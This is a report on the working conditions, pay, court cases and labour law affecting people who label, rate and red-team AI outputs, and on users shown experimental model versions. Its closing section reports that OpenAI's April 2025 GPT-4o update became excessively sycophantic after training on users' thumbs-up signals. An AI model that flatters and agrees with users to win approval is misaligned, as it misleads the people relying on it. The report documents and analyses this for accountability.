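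Google DeepMind has adopted rules that deal more directly with pay. *Process and Outcomes of the DeepMind and PAI Collaboration*, from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organisations, describes a ban on rejecting large numbers of tasks at once without a reason. Such rejections can leave workers unpaid and lower the ratings they need to get more work. DeepMind also promises to pay people for their time unless there is clear evidence of fraud, and to use only vendors whose workers receive cash rather than vouchers.

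Microsoft and Meta describe their commitments in more general terms. Microsoft's *Reviewer training* mentions wellness support for people who review disturbing content while enforcing the company's policies, which is a different job from comparing Copilot's outputs. Meta told TIME that its outsourcing partners had to provide "industry-leading pay, benefits and support", a standard that guarantees little if the whole industry pays badly. Perrigo reports that Facebook moderators at Sama earned as little as $1.50 an hour.

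### OpenAI's contract with Sama

The 2023 TIME investigation gives an unusually full record of one contract, between OpenAI and Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. Perrigo interviewed four Sama employees and reviewed hundreds of pages of documents from both companies, including payslips.

Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of text passages, many describing sexual abuse, violence or self-harm. About three dozen workers labelled the passages to train a detector, which OpenAI later built into ChatGPT to filter its outputs. Much of the text appeared to come from the internet, so the work was closer to content moderation than to comparing model outputs.

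The three contracts were worth about $200,000 in total, and OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 per hour of work. Sama disputed much of what its employees said about their pay and conditions.

| | Employees and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Average time per passage | 2.2 to 3.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
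| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; some had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions at any time |

The difference in workload matters because passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes just to read a 1,000-word passage, longer than the average time the employees described.

Employees took home between 11 and 16 per cent of the $12.50 contract rate, or up to 30 per cent if Sama's highest pay figure is correct. Sama declined to say which jobs paid near the top of its range. It said the contract rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders, so the gap between that rate and employees' pay is not the same as profit.

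The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of about $170 a month. They could take home at most $1.44 an hour, if they exceeded every target. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, though that figure may be before tax.

Sama paid a bonus of about $70 a month for the explicit material, or 41 per cent of the basic salary. Assuming 20 shifts a month, the bonus comes to roughly 1.4 to 2.3 cents per passage at the workload the employees described, or 5 cents at the workload Sama described.

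All four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred, and one had recurring visions of something he had read. Four people out of about 36 are too few to show how common such harm was, especially since those who agreed to speak may have been the worst affected. The evidence on pay is stronger because it includes payslips.

OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. Its "previous understanding" was that workers could refuse any work without penalty, would have individual counselling and would see only a limited amount of explicit content. The employees' accounts contradict the part about counselling. If they are right, OpenAI was relying on protections it had not adequately checked.

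#### How the contract ended

In February 2022, Sama started a separate project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, or about 56 cents each, and a billing document listed some of them as child sexual abuse. According to Sama, OpenAI asked for illegal categories only after the work had begun. OpenAI said there had been a miscommunication, that it had never wanted such images, and that it had not opened them.

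Within weeks Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Employees said managers had also blamed publicity from an earlier TIME investigation into Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the labellers moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work had been "a way to provide for our families".

Ending the contract therefore stopped the exposures but cost the workers income. A vendor could avoid this by getting the developer to agree in advance to pay wages for a notice period if either side stops a project because it is harmful.

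### Pay and conditions since the investigation

Data workers in the United States, like those in Kenya, face low pay and poor support. The Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for a report. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter of those surveyed relied on public assistance, and only 23 per cent had health insurance from their employer.

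Hourly rates overstate what many of these workers earn for their time. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight, but only 30 per cent said they were paid when no tasks were available. Counting waiting time, someone with the median wage and median paid hours earns about $13.60 an hour if they wait three unpaid hours a week, and about $11.80 if they wait eight.

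A Google rater who described the job in Fortune (2024) had the same problem, sometimes waiting hours without pay for a task. Once one appeared, the rater had only a few minutes on a timer to judge a search result, usually one generated by AI. Such time pressure seems common. In the survey, more than half of the workers with time estimates felt that these were often too short for accurate work.

The survey covered many kinds of data work, so it does not show what people earn specifically for reading harmful outputs. A technology workers' union helped run it, and people with complaints may have been more willing to respond. Even so, the results weaken the argument that poor conditions exist only where labour is cheapest.

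In Kenya, workers still report severe effects. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), Michael Geoffrey Asia says he spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company, then worked a second job exchanging sexual messages with customers under different personas. He developed insomnia and PTSD and had sexual difficulties with his wife. His case doesn't show how much each job contributed to these problems, and the second job resembles the role playing that researchers have linked to distress in red-teamers.

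Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan organisation that campaigns for better pay, mental health support and less restrictive confidentiality agreements. Koebler reports that many data labellers earn only a few dollars a day. Several workers have sued Sama, which announced in 2023 that it would stop content moderation but still has a base in Nairobi.

### How contract terms shift the cost

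Vendors often pay by the task. Under a contract from the data-labelling company HumanSignal, workers are independent contractors who are paid for completed tasks and have no salary. In Claru AI's *Annotator Master Services Agreement*, each project a worker accepts becomes a separate agreement with its own deadline and standards for acceptable work. These terms let a vendor avoid paying for time that produces nothing it can sell, including the time a worker needs to recover from an upsetting output.

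Suppose a rater earns 50 cents an item and can finish 30 items an hour, which comes to $15. If the rater reads a distressing item, skips it and takes ten minutes to recover, they lose $2.50 during the break and earn nothing for reading the item. An hourly wage would remove both losses, unless the vendor also set a quota.

The loss can be much larger if a long task pays only on completion. A rater who leaves a one-hour, $15 task after ten minutes loses $2.50 for work already done, while one who leaves after 50 minutes loses $12.50. The pressure to continue therefore grows during the task. A developer could remove this pressure by paying raters for the part they complete.

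#### Confidentiality agreements

Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since raters may see unreleased models or private conversations, and red-teamers may learn about faults that others could exploit. But a broad confidentiality agreement can stop workers from telling friends, doctors or future applicants what the job involves. The African moderators in earlier interviews described this kind of isolation.

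Secrecy also affects pay, because applicants cannot ask for more to cover a risk they do not know about. When workers know what a job involves, employers have to offer more for unpleasant or dangerous work, or people will choose other jobs. A narrower confidentiality agreement could protect models and users while expressly allowing workers to discuss their pay, symptoms and the general type of material they see.

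#### Short contracts

Some symptoms may appear only after a project has ended. By then, an independent contractor may have no manager to tell and no access to the vendor's counselling. The vendor's records will list the project as completed, and the former rater will have to pay for treatment or go without it. At a hypothetical price of $150, one therapy session would cost the median worker in the US survey ten hours' pay.

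Google's six months of support after a moderator leaves would cover some of this cost. Six months may be too short, because former moderators in the African survey who had left longer ago were no less distressed than those who had left more recently. A person who has worked for several vendors may find it hard to show which job caused the harm, so perhaps no vendor will accept responsibility.

### Why designers give weak warnings

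Clear warnings would at least let raters decide whether to take a task before they start it. For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who had designed crowdsourced tasks with sensitive content, 16 in industry and seven in academia. Nine had asked workers to write prompts intended to provoke harmful outputs.

The designers had no common standard for when to warn workers. One assumed that the internet had already desensitised most workers, while another discussed with colleagues how much harmful content was acceptable. Some relied on keywords such as "toxicity" or a vague mention of sensitive material. Others named the type of content or warned that it might cause fear and depression.

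Designers had several reasons to tell workers less about the material. Two said that thorough screening or warnings could leave them with too few workers and delay the project. Others feared that a warning would influence workers' answers. One turned off a platform filter that limited the task to workers who had agreed to sensitive work, because the study needed people who would react to the material.

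Researchers studying spontaneous reactions can reasonably worry that a warning will influence answers. That is a weaker reason to withhold warnings when collecting preferences, because a rater can't infer from a general warning about sexual violence which of two outputs is better. The warning could still change who takes part, since people who dislike such material may leave, but a developer can recruit more people or pay more instead of hiding the risk.

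Designers also faced few consequences for failing to warn workers. One said their company had guidelines but would not discipline anyone who ignored them. Another reused a supervisor's template without changing it. All seven academics said ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people. Qian and colleagues found only one company where a separate department checked each task before release.

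Harm was easy to miss once a task was over. One platform offered a feedback form only to workers who finished, so those who left because they were upset could not use it. One designer had stopped asking for feedback because they believed workers exaggerated their difficulties. Other designers changed their practice after complaints, including one who heard from a worker that a task had given him PTSD.

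Some designers thought good warnings improved the data. One noticed more short, vague answers when workers got too little warning, and another believed honest descriptions attracted better workers. The study did not test these impressions. The designers had volunteered to talk about worker wellbeing, so they may be more careful than most.

Qian and colleagues note that there is still little public information about how the large commercial services DataAnnotation, Surge AI and Scale AI's Remotasks disclose risks.

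### What workers wanted

For *Worker Discretion Advised*, the same research group (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) asked 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of crowdsourcing platforms to help design better warnings. In separate one-hour sessions, participants described their experiences, proposed ideas and commented on mock-ups that varied in how specific the warnings were and how much control they gave to workers and designers.

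Workers wanted to know what a task contained and how severe the content was. One found a task upsetting even though its designer had apparently not considered it sensitive. Another wanted to skip distressing sections but felt there was "no option than to complete it". Several thought people who stopped because of the content should receive part of the payment, and at least one designer agreed, since unfinished work could still be useful.

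Workers disagreed about filters that would hide sensitive tasks. Some preferred to judge each task separately because a filter might leave them with too little work. Others wanted to block particular categories, and one put mental health ahead of having more tasks. Workers do not always know their limits in advance. One did not know that they never wanted to see someone injured until a task showed them a violent fight.

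One designer worried that most workers would turn such a filter on, leaving too few participants. If the designer is right, that suggests many people now do these tasks because they lack a good way to avoid them. A shortage of volunteers would show the developer that the pay or protections were inadequate.

#### Warnings with numbers

One platform representative suggested telling workers the chance of seeing a particular kind of harm, such as one in 100. This is more useful than calling a task "sensitive", but a chance per item can mislead people who do many items. At that rate, a rater who judges 300 items in a day would see three harmful items on average and have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The warning should therefore also give the expected number of exposures per shift.

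The representative also proposed letting workers choose between one harmful question and several harmless ones for the same pay. Their choices could help a developer estimate how much harm a query does. But people who are short of time may accept more harm than they otherwise would, and workers have a choice only if the platform has enough harmless work.

#### Higher pay

One worker reported earning $12.50 an hour for this work, which is also the rate OpenAI paid Sama for each worker's time. Several workers suggested $30 to $50 an hour, or 2.4 to 4 times as much. One designer proposed that platforms charge 2 to 5 per cent more for sensitive tasks, which would add at most 63 cents an hour to a $12.50 wage.

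Some designers objected that higher pay could tempt vulnerable people to ignore warnings. This is a risk, but people who badly need money may accept the task even at low pay, and would then receive less for it. Paying people who stop early would reduce the financial pressure more directly. One designer suggested not advertising the higher rate, but that would make it harder for workers to decide whether the risk was worthwhile.

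Warnings and consent forms can also protect companies more than workers. A platform representative told Qian and colleagues that asking people to opt in "gives the company or the employer some cover". In an older case, YouTube moderators had to sign a form acknowledging that their work could cause PTSD. Signing was officially voluntary, but Android Central, citing The Verge, reports that some moderators were threatened with dismissal if they refused.

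Most participants in the design sessions came through referrals, and 11 workers cannot represent crowdworkers as a whole. Qian and colleagues also gave priority to workers' accounts when participants disagreed. The sessions are useful for finding problems and possible solutions, but it would take a trial to show whether partial pay or better warnings reduce distress.

### The case for vendors

Vendors provide work that many people want. The Communications Workers of America found that data workers value its flexibility and accessibility, and HumanSignal's contract lets them work for other companies at the same time. TIME reported Sama's claim that it had helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. The labellers who objected to losing the OpenAI project clearly preferred it to their alternatives.

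A vendor can also provide support that a small developer could not. Google's standards call for a specialist wellness team, and for someone with crisis training to be on site whenever moderators are working. A vendor with several clients can split that cost among them and move upset workers to a harmless project, while a developer with only one project may have nowhere to move them. Vendors can also refuse work, as Sama did when it stopped collecting images for OpenAI.

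Some vendors say they aim to pay above the minimum wage, as Appen does in its *Crowd Code of Ethics*. Independent assessments suggest that standards vary widely. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates working conditions, gave five online work platforms 7 or 8 points out of 10 and nine others no more than 2. It awards points only when there is evidence that a platform meets its standards, so a low score can mean either bad conditions or a failure to document good ones. The high scores show that platforms can meet most of Fairwork's standards and stay in business.

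These advantages depend on there being enough suitable work and a developer that pays for the support. If developers choose the cheapest bid, a vendor that offers paid breaks and counselling may lose the contract to one that does not. Requiring every bidder to meet a minimum standard would remove that disadvantage.

### Who checks the promises

Developers and vendors can blame each other when conditions are poor. OpenAI said that Sama managed its workers' pay and support. USC Annenberg's *The troubling reality of content moderation* reports that, in a dispute over raters at Appen, a Google spokesperson said Appen set their pay, hours and tasks as their employer. That may be legally correct, but a developer that sets the budget, the material and the deadline also limits what a vendor can offer its workers.

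Developers could learn a good deal by asking vendors better questions before signing a contract. Vendor guidance from Partnership on AI (2024) suggests asking how many workers left in the past year and why, whether they can move to another project, and how they can raise a complaint. A high resignation rate would be a useful warning, though a low one is weak evidence of good conditions.

Google periodically reviews whether its suppliers comply with its wellness standards, and suppliers should report to Google at least every quarter. But the standards do not require Google to publish the results. Fairwork's AI principles offer an outside check. A company earns the point for safe conditions only if it identifies risks such as traumatic content, acts to reduce them and monitors the results.

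In June 2025 an international alliance of content moderators asked TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI to adopt mental health protections throughout their supply chains (UNI Global Union, *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain*, 2025). It based its proposals on surveys and interviews with moderators in six countries. The alliance also wants employers to let unions contact workers and to bargain with those unions (UNI Global Union, *The People Behind the Screens*). A union could report a missed break or a refused transfer without naming the worker, which would help raters who fear losing their next task if they complain themselves.

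## Court cases and labour law

Workers who cannot hold a company to its promises through a union or an audit may still be able to sue. Most cases so far involve content moderators, and few have led to payment. Facebook settled with moderators in the United States, and a Spanish court recognised one moderator's illness as a work injury. Courts have not reached a final judgment on the Kenyan claims against Meta, Facebook's owner, after more than four years. No court appears to have awarded damages for the psychological effects of rating or provoking AI outputs.

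The table separates claimants' allegations from court findings. A settlement ends a claim without deciding whether the allegations were true, so it is neither.

| Case | Companies involved | Held to be the employer | Harm | Who has paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook moderators, US, 2018 | Facebook | No ruling | Alleged: PTSD and other illness | Facebook, in a $52 million settlement |
| Facebook moderators, Kenya, 2022 and 2023 | Meta, Sama, Majorel | Meta, in a pre-trial ruling | Alleged: mental illness, trafficking, unfair dismissal | No damages yet |
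| One moderator, Spain, 2024 | A subsidiary of Telus | The subsidiary | Found: mental illness caused by work | Work-accident insurance |
| AI contractors, US, 2025 | Scale AI and two related firms | No ruling | Alleged: mental illness and moral injury | No known payment |
| Former Sama workers, Kenya, 2026 | Meta, Sama | No ruling | Alleged: forced labour, exposure to abuse | No known payment |

### Facebook's settlement in the United States

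Selena Scola moderated Facebook posts through a contractor, PRO Unlimited, and sued Facebook in 2018. She said nine months of the work had given her PTSD, according to ZDNet's *Facebook to pay $52 million to former content moderators*. Her lawyers said that touching a computer mouse or entering a cold building could set off her symptoms, Alabama Public Radio (2020) reported.

Facebook agreed in 2020 to a $52 million settlement. It covered people who had moderated Facebook content in California, Arizona, Texas or Florida between September 2015 and August 2020, including those who worked for vendors, according to Top Class Actions, a site that tracks such cases. Law & Crime puts the number of moderators covered at 11,250. Moderators in other countries received nothing from the settlement.

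Every member of the group received $1,000, which they could spend on a medical screening or anything else. Those with a diagnosed mental health condition could get another $1,500, according to the technology site Input. Further payments, up to $50,000, depended on the treatment a person was likely to need.

The flat payments took $11.25 million, leaving at most $40.75 million, before lawyers' fees, for people with a diagnosis. The moderators' lawyers expected about half the group to qualify for more than $1,000. If they were right, the average extra payment could not have exceeded about $7,200. The fund could have paid the maximum to only about 800 people, or 7 per cent of the group.

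Making payment depend on a diagnosis directs money to the people who are most ill and spares them a trial over what caused the illness. It also excludes people who cannot get a diagnosis in time. Facebook's moderators received their first payment and a claim form in October 2021 and had to return the form by March 14, 2022, so anyone whose symptoms appeared later apparently could not claim for them. A similar scheme for AI raters would need to accept diagnoses other than PTSD, since a rater who read about an invented assault may not meet the definition of PTSD.

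No court decided whether the work had made Scola ill, and companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Input therefore goes too far in describing the settlement as official recognition of the toll on moderators. The settlement did help later moderators. According to the PR Newswire press release *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators*, it required Facebook's vendors to provide sessions with licensed counsellors.

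### The Kenyan cases

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and attempts to stop workers from forming a union. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would close its moderation centre and dismissed more than 180 moderators. Many of them sued in March. They say that Sama dismissed them for organising, and that Meta told Majorel, the vendor that took over the work, not to hire them, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging unfair termination*.

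Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because it was not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. Nothias, a researcher at New York University, describes how judges rejected these arguments:

- In February 2023 a judge refused to remove Meta from Motaung's case, partly because it earned advertising revenue in Kenya.
- Later that year another judge held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's own software to review posts.
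- In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that both cases could go ahead in Kenya.

The "true employer" ruling came before the trial, so the court could still reach a different conclusion after hearing all the evidence. In June 2023 a judge also ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care, and Sama to keep paying the moderators, while the case continued. After settlement talks failed, the court refused the moderators' request to hold Meta in contempt over unpaid wages, as The Star reported in *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023).

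The moderators want 25.9 billion shillings for 185 people, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. That is 140 million shillings each, or about $1.1 million, more than twenty times the maximum in the US settlement. Claimants choose the sum they ask for, so it is a poor guide to what a court would award. The moderators' medical evidence includes PTSD diagnoses for more than 140 of them.

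The court postponed rulings in both cases in February 2026. In April it ordered a Meta official to face questioning about her written evidence, including her statement that Meta took no part in hiring or firing moderators, according to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026). By then it had combined the two cases but had not set a date for the main hearing. The dispute was still open in November, when a Kenyan rights group renewed calls for compensation, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026).

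Sama may no longer be able to pay. In April 2026 it announced 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended a major contract, the American broadcaster WHIO reported. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that Sama told creditors in November that it was closing and selling its assets. Creditors in a liquidation share whatever is left, and people with an undecided claim are in a weak position to collect. The moderators may therefore receive nothing unless they can hold Meta responsible.

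#### A newer claim about AI training

Thirty former Sama workers brought another suit in 2026. Their work was closer to AI rating, and part of it was labelling video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses to train AI (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). One worker says that every item he saw on his first day was sexual, that this was not in his job description, and that when he protested, Sama gave him a confidentiality agreement to sign. He lost his job in April 2026.

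The workers want the court to cancel the confidentiality agreement and award them 3.6 billion shillings. Muthoni also gives the claim as 100 million shillings each, which would total only 3 billion for thirty people. These are allegations, and Meta and Sama have denied similar ones in the older case. If the court cancels the agreement, the ruling could help even data workers who never win compensation by letting them talk about their work.

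### A work injury in Barcelona

In January 2024 a labour court in Barcelona ruled that a moderator's mental illness was a work accident instead of an ordinary illness. He had reviewed Facebook and Instagram posts for a local subsidiary of Telus, a Canadian outsourcing company. Spanish law counts an illness that is not on the official list of occupational diseases as a work accident only if the work was its sole cause, and the court found that it was.

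The classification affects who pays for sick leave, and how much. In Spain, someone with an ordinary illness normally receives no benefit for the first three days, then 60 per cent of a reference wage until the twentieth day and 75 per cent after that. After a work accident, employer-funded insurance pays 75 per cent from the day after the accident. The ruling did not make Meta the moderator's employer or order it to pay damages.

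Telus cut 2,062 jobs in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. A small union has asked a court to cancel the dismissals, which it calls retaliation. It says that more than half of the dismissed workers had begun legal action over pay differences between languages, and that some had also sued over the psychological toll of the work (The Straits Times, *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs*, 2026). Meta's lawyer told the court in September 2026 that Meta's relationship with the Telus subsidiary was "purely commercial". The court had not yet ruled.

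### The Scale AI lawsuit

On January 17, 2025, contractors who had helped train AI models sued Scale AI, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem in a federal court in California. Scale AI supplies training data to AI developers, and Outlier is its platform for contractors. *AI Trainers Exposed to 'Deeply Unsettling' Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025) reports that the contractors accuse the companies of failing to tell them accurately how disturbing the material would be. The contractors allege that they suffered depression, anxiety, PTSD and moral injury, according to Workforce Bulletin, a publication by employment lawyers.

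*Schuster v. Scale AI* is the most direct legal test of the harms that raters and red-teamers describe. No court appears to have decided whether the work injured the contractors or whether Scale AI was their employer.

A contractor sued Scale AI in December 2024, alleging that it wrongly classified workers as independent contractors and underpaid them. He also said it gave them too little time to write safety data, such as responses to questions about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024). The US Department of Labor dropped its investigation of Scale AI while this suit and another over wages were still at an early stage, the local news site Gazetteer SF reported. That leaves more of the enforcement to the contractors and their lawyers.

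### Obstacles to a successful claim

#### Contractor status

Sick pay, minimum wages and workers' compensation usually apply only to employees. A contractor who wants them must first show that the contract misdescribes the relationship. California makes this easier than most places do, because its "ABC" test presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things:

- The worker is free from the company's control.
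- The work is outside the company's usual business.
- The worker has an independent business of the same kind.

A vendor that sells human judgments of AI outputs would find it hard to prove the second point about the people who make those judgments. The developer that buys the judgments is further removed from these workers and can argue that the vendor is their employer, even if the developer wrote the instructions and chose the outputs.

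#### Arbitration clauses

Many American employment and contractor agreements include a clause that requires workers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. When a worker sues, the company asks the judge to enforce the clause. The worker can argue that the clause is invalid or grossly unfair, but if the judge enforces it, the lawsuit stops. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that employers may also use such clauses to prevent workers from bringing claims as a group.

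A rater with a $3,000 claim for therapy will struggle to find a lawyer, while 10,000 raters with the same claim together have a case worth $30 million. Arbitration is mostly private, so one rater's win may not help others. Some law firms have responded by filing thousands of individual claims at once, which is expensive for companies that have agreed to pay the arbitration fees.

#### Companies in other countries

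Workers who sue a foreign developer must first show that the local court has jurisdiction over it. In Motaung's case, the Court of Appeal decided that point 28 months after the filing. Such delays are particularly hard on migrant workers, who may lose their right to stay in the country along with their job. Workers who win a final judgment may still not be paid. If Meta refused to pay and had too few assets in Kenya, the moderators would probably have to ask a court in the United States or Ireland to enforce the judgment.

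#### Proof of cause

A person who sues for an illness has to show that the work probably caused it. Surveys are of limited help. Among the Seattle workers in *I've Seen Enough*, 42 per cent of moderators and 31 per cent of the others had probable depression. If the groups were otherwise alike, moderation would account for 11 of every 42 cases among moderators, a chance of about 26 per cent that it caused any one moderator's depression.

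Courts in many countries require a probability above 50 per cent that the work caused the illness. On these figures alone, every depressed moderator would lose, even though the work had made 11 in every 100 moderators ill. For moderators to win on group statistics alone, their rate of illness would have to be more than double the normal rate. Evidence about the individual can raise the probability, such as nightmares that repeat what the person saw at work. To show such a link, a rater would need records of which outputs they had seen, and usually only the vendor or developer has those.

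#### Workers' compensation

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays for injuries at work without proof that the employer was at fault. In return, employees generally cannot sue their employer for negligence. The insurance covers treatment and part of lost wages, but does not pay damages for suffering.

Workers' compensation rules often exclude or restrict claims for psychological injuries. Florida, for example, generally does not cover mental illness without a physical injury, except for PTSD in emergency workers. Facebook moderators in Florida could therefore collect from the settlement for illnesses that workers' compensation would normally exclude. California does cover such illnesses, but usually only if the person has a recognised diagnosis, has worked for the employer for at least six months, and can show that the job contributed more than all other causes combined. Moral injury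 is not a recognised diagnosis, so by itself it would not meet the first condition. A rater on a three-month contract, however ill, would normally fail the six-month requirement.

If a court decides that contractors in cases like *Schuster* are employees, they gain wage rights but may lose the right to sue for negligence and have to rely on workers' compensation instead. If they remain contractors, they can sue for negligence but have no insurance while their case is pending. Scola avoided part of this problem by suing Facebook, the client of the vendor she worked for. Workers who sue the client have to show that it owed them a duty of care, which is easier if it controlled how they did the work.

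### Using data rights instead

European privacy law protects contractors as well as employees, so data workers can use it without first settling who employs them. Okinyi and Oyange (2026), of the African Content Moderators Union, describe using it to audit working conditions in Kenya and Nigeria. Moderators can use data requests to get employment contracts and confidentiality agreements that their employers never gave them.

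Kauna Malgwi, a former Facebook moderator, made such a request to Sama, which had an office in the Netherlands. She received some payslips and part of her confidentiality agreement, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Facebook also sent her data, which suggested that Sama had passed on information about her. Records like these could help show how closely a developer was involved with a vendor's workers. A list of completed tasks could also help a rater prove exposure to harmful outputs.

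In October 2026 the privacy group noyb complained about how Scale AI's Outlier platform tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you’re working on?* (2026). If the complaints succeed, regulators can fine the company and order it to change how it uses data. They cannot make it provide sick pay or counselling, and the fines do not go to the workers. Data rights also belong to individuals, so workers may have to file separate requests to find out what happened to a whole team.

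### Rules that could shift the cost

#### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive gave member countries until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to companies that organise paid work at a client's request, at least partly online, and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It expressly includes work done entirely online, so a platform that assigns rating tasks by algorithm would probably be covered.

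The directive covers work done inside the EU, wherever the platform is based. It covers a rater in Madrid who works for a Californian platform, but not one in Nairobi who works for a Spanish platform.

The EU Platform Work Directive mainly affects contractor status. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Each country applies its own definition of control, so similar raters could be classified differently in different countries. For contracts that began before December 2, 2026, the presumption applies only to work from that date onwards, so it is little help with past injuries. Countries must also give people who work through an intermediary the same protection as those who deal directly with the platform.

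The directive requires platforms to assess the psychological risks that their automated systems create for employees and to take preventive measures. A countdown timer that puts raters under excessive pressure would clearly fall under this rule. It is less certain that the rule covers disturbing content, because it concerns the automated system and not the task itself. But if an algorithm decides which rater sees which harmful output, there is a good argument that the platform has to assess the risks of those assignments too. General EU safety law also protects raters who count as employees, by making employers responsible for every aspect of health at work.

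Another provision bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. This prevents intrusive surveillance, but it also seems to rule out software that detects distress and reduces a rater's exposure. Software that counted harmful outputs and stopped at a fixed limit would avoid this problem, since it would need only a record of what the rater had seen.

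Workers in countries that missed the deadline are in a weaker position. A directive is an instruction to governments, so a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until national law includes it.

#### International Labour Organization standards

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, has been working on rules for digital platforms that could cover workers outside Europe. In June 2025 its annual conference decided on a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, and left the final text for the June 2026 session. The 2025 draft defined platform workers to include people of any employment status. That would help contractors, whom the EU directive's safety duties cover only if they count as employees.

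ILO standards already address psychological harm. The ILO's 1981 convention on occupational safety defines health to include mental as well as physical elements, and its list of occupational diseases has included PTSD since 2010. Since 2022 the ILO has also treated a safe and healthy workplace as a fundamental right, which all member countries must respect even if they have not ratified the relevant conventions.

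These standards do not give a rater a direct claim against a developer. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and their governments then have to pass and enforce suitable laws. Countries that compete for outsourced data work may hesitate, for fear of losing contracts like those Meta ended in Nairobi and Barcelona.

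## Users who see experimental outputs

Labour law does not protect people who judge a model's outputs while using it for their own purposes. Developers collect preferences from raters and from these users, and test new versions of their models on these users. The users are not paid, and many don't know they are taking part in a test.

### How products collect preferences

ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers side by side and asks which one the user prefers. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, quotes a notice telling users they are giving feedback on a new version. The writer wanted a way to turn the comparisons off and was deleting every chat in which one appeared. Google AI Studio, a site for trying out Google's models, has similar voting. According to Google's *Feedback policies*, the company records the conversation and any uploaded files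 along with the vote.

Clicking a thumbs up or thumbs down is voluntary but can reveal more than users expect. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that people who have opted out of training can still give feedback, and that this feedback includes the entire conversation.

In an A/B test, a developer gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with that of everyone else. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such tests on a small number of users, in which the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The description does not mention telling users about the test or letting them decline. OpenAI also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which users would volunteer to try a version before its release.

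Arena, a public site for comparing AI models, attracts users who want to test them. Arena's *FAQ* explains that developers supply unreleased models under codenames, and that voters learn which models they compared only after voting.

| Method | Does the user know? | Can the user decline? | Who sees the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side answers | Yes, if there is a notice | Can ignore the question, but has already seen the answers | Users the developer selects |
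| Thumbs up or down | Yes | Yes | Any user |
| A/B test | Often not | Only by not using the product | Random users |
| Early access | Yes | Yes | Volunteers |
| Public voting site | Yes, but not which models are answering | Yes | Volunteers |

None of the companies' descriptions mentions screening users for vulnerability. Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026) requires users to state that they are 18 or old enough to sign a contract, and to accept all risks from using the outputs, which Arena has no duty to screen. The terms forbid paying for votes. They also treat a model's outputs as the user's own content, which may not include violence or sexually explicit material, so a user who gets a violent reply to a harmless question has technically broken the rules.

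### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered and agreed with users too much. The company had trained the update on several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping this sycophancy in check.

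The update did well in most tests before its release. It generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees told the newspaper that people in the test liked this version's answers better and returned to it on more days.

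Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Its release process had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression. The company chose to trust the users' reactions and later called this "the wrong call".

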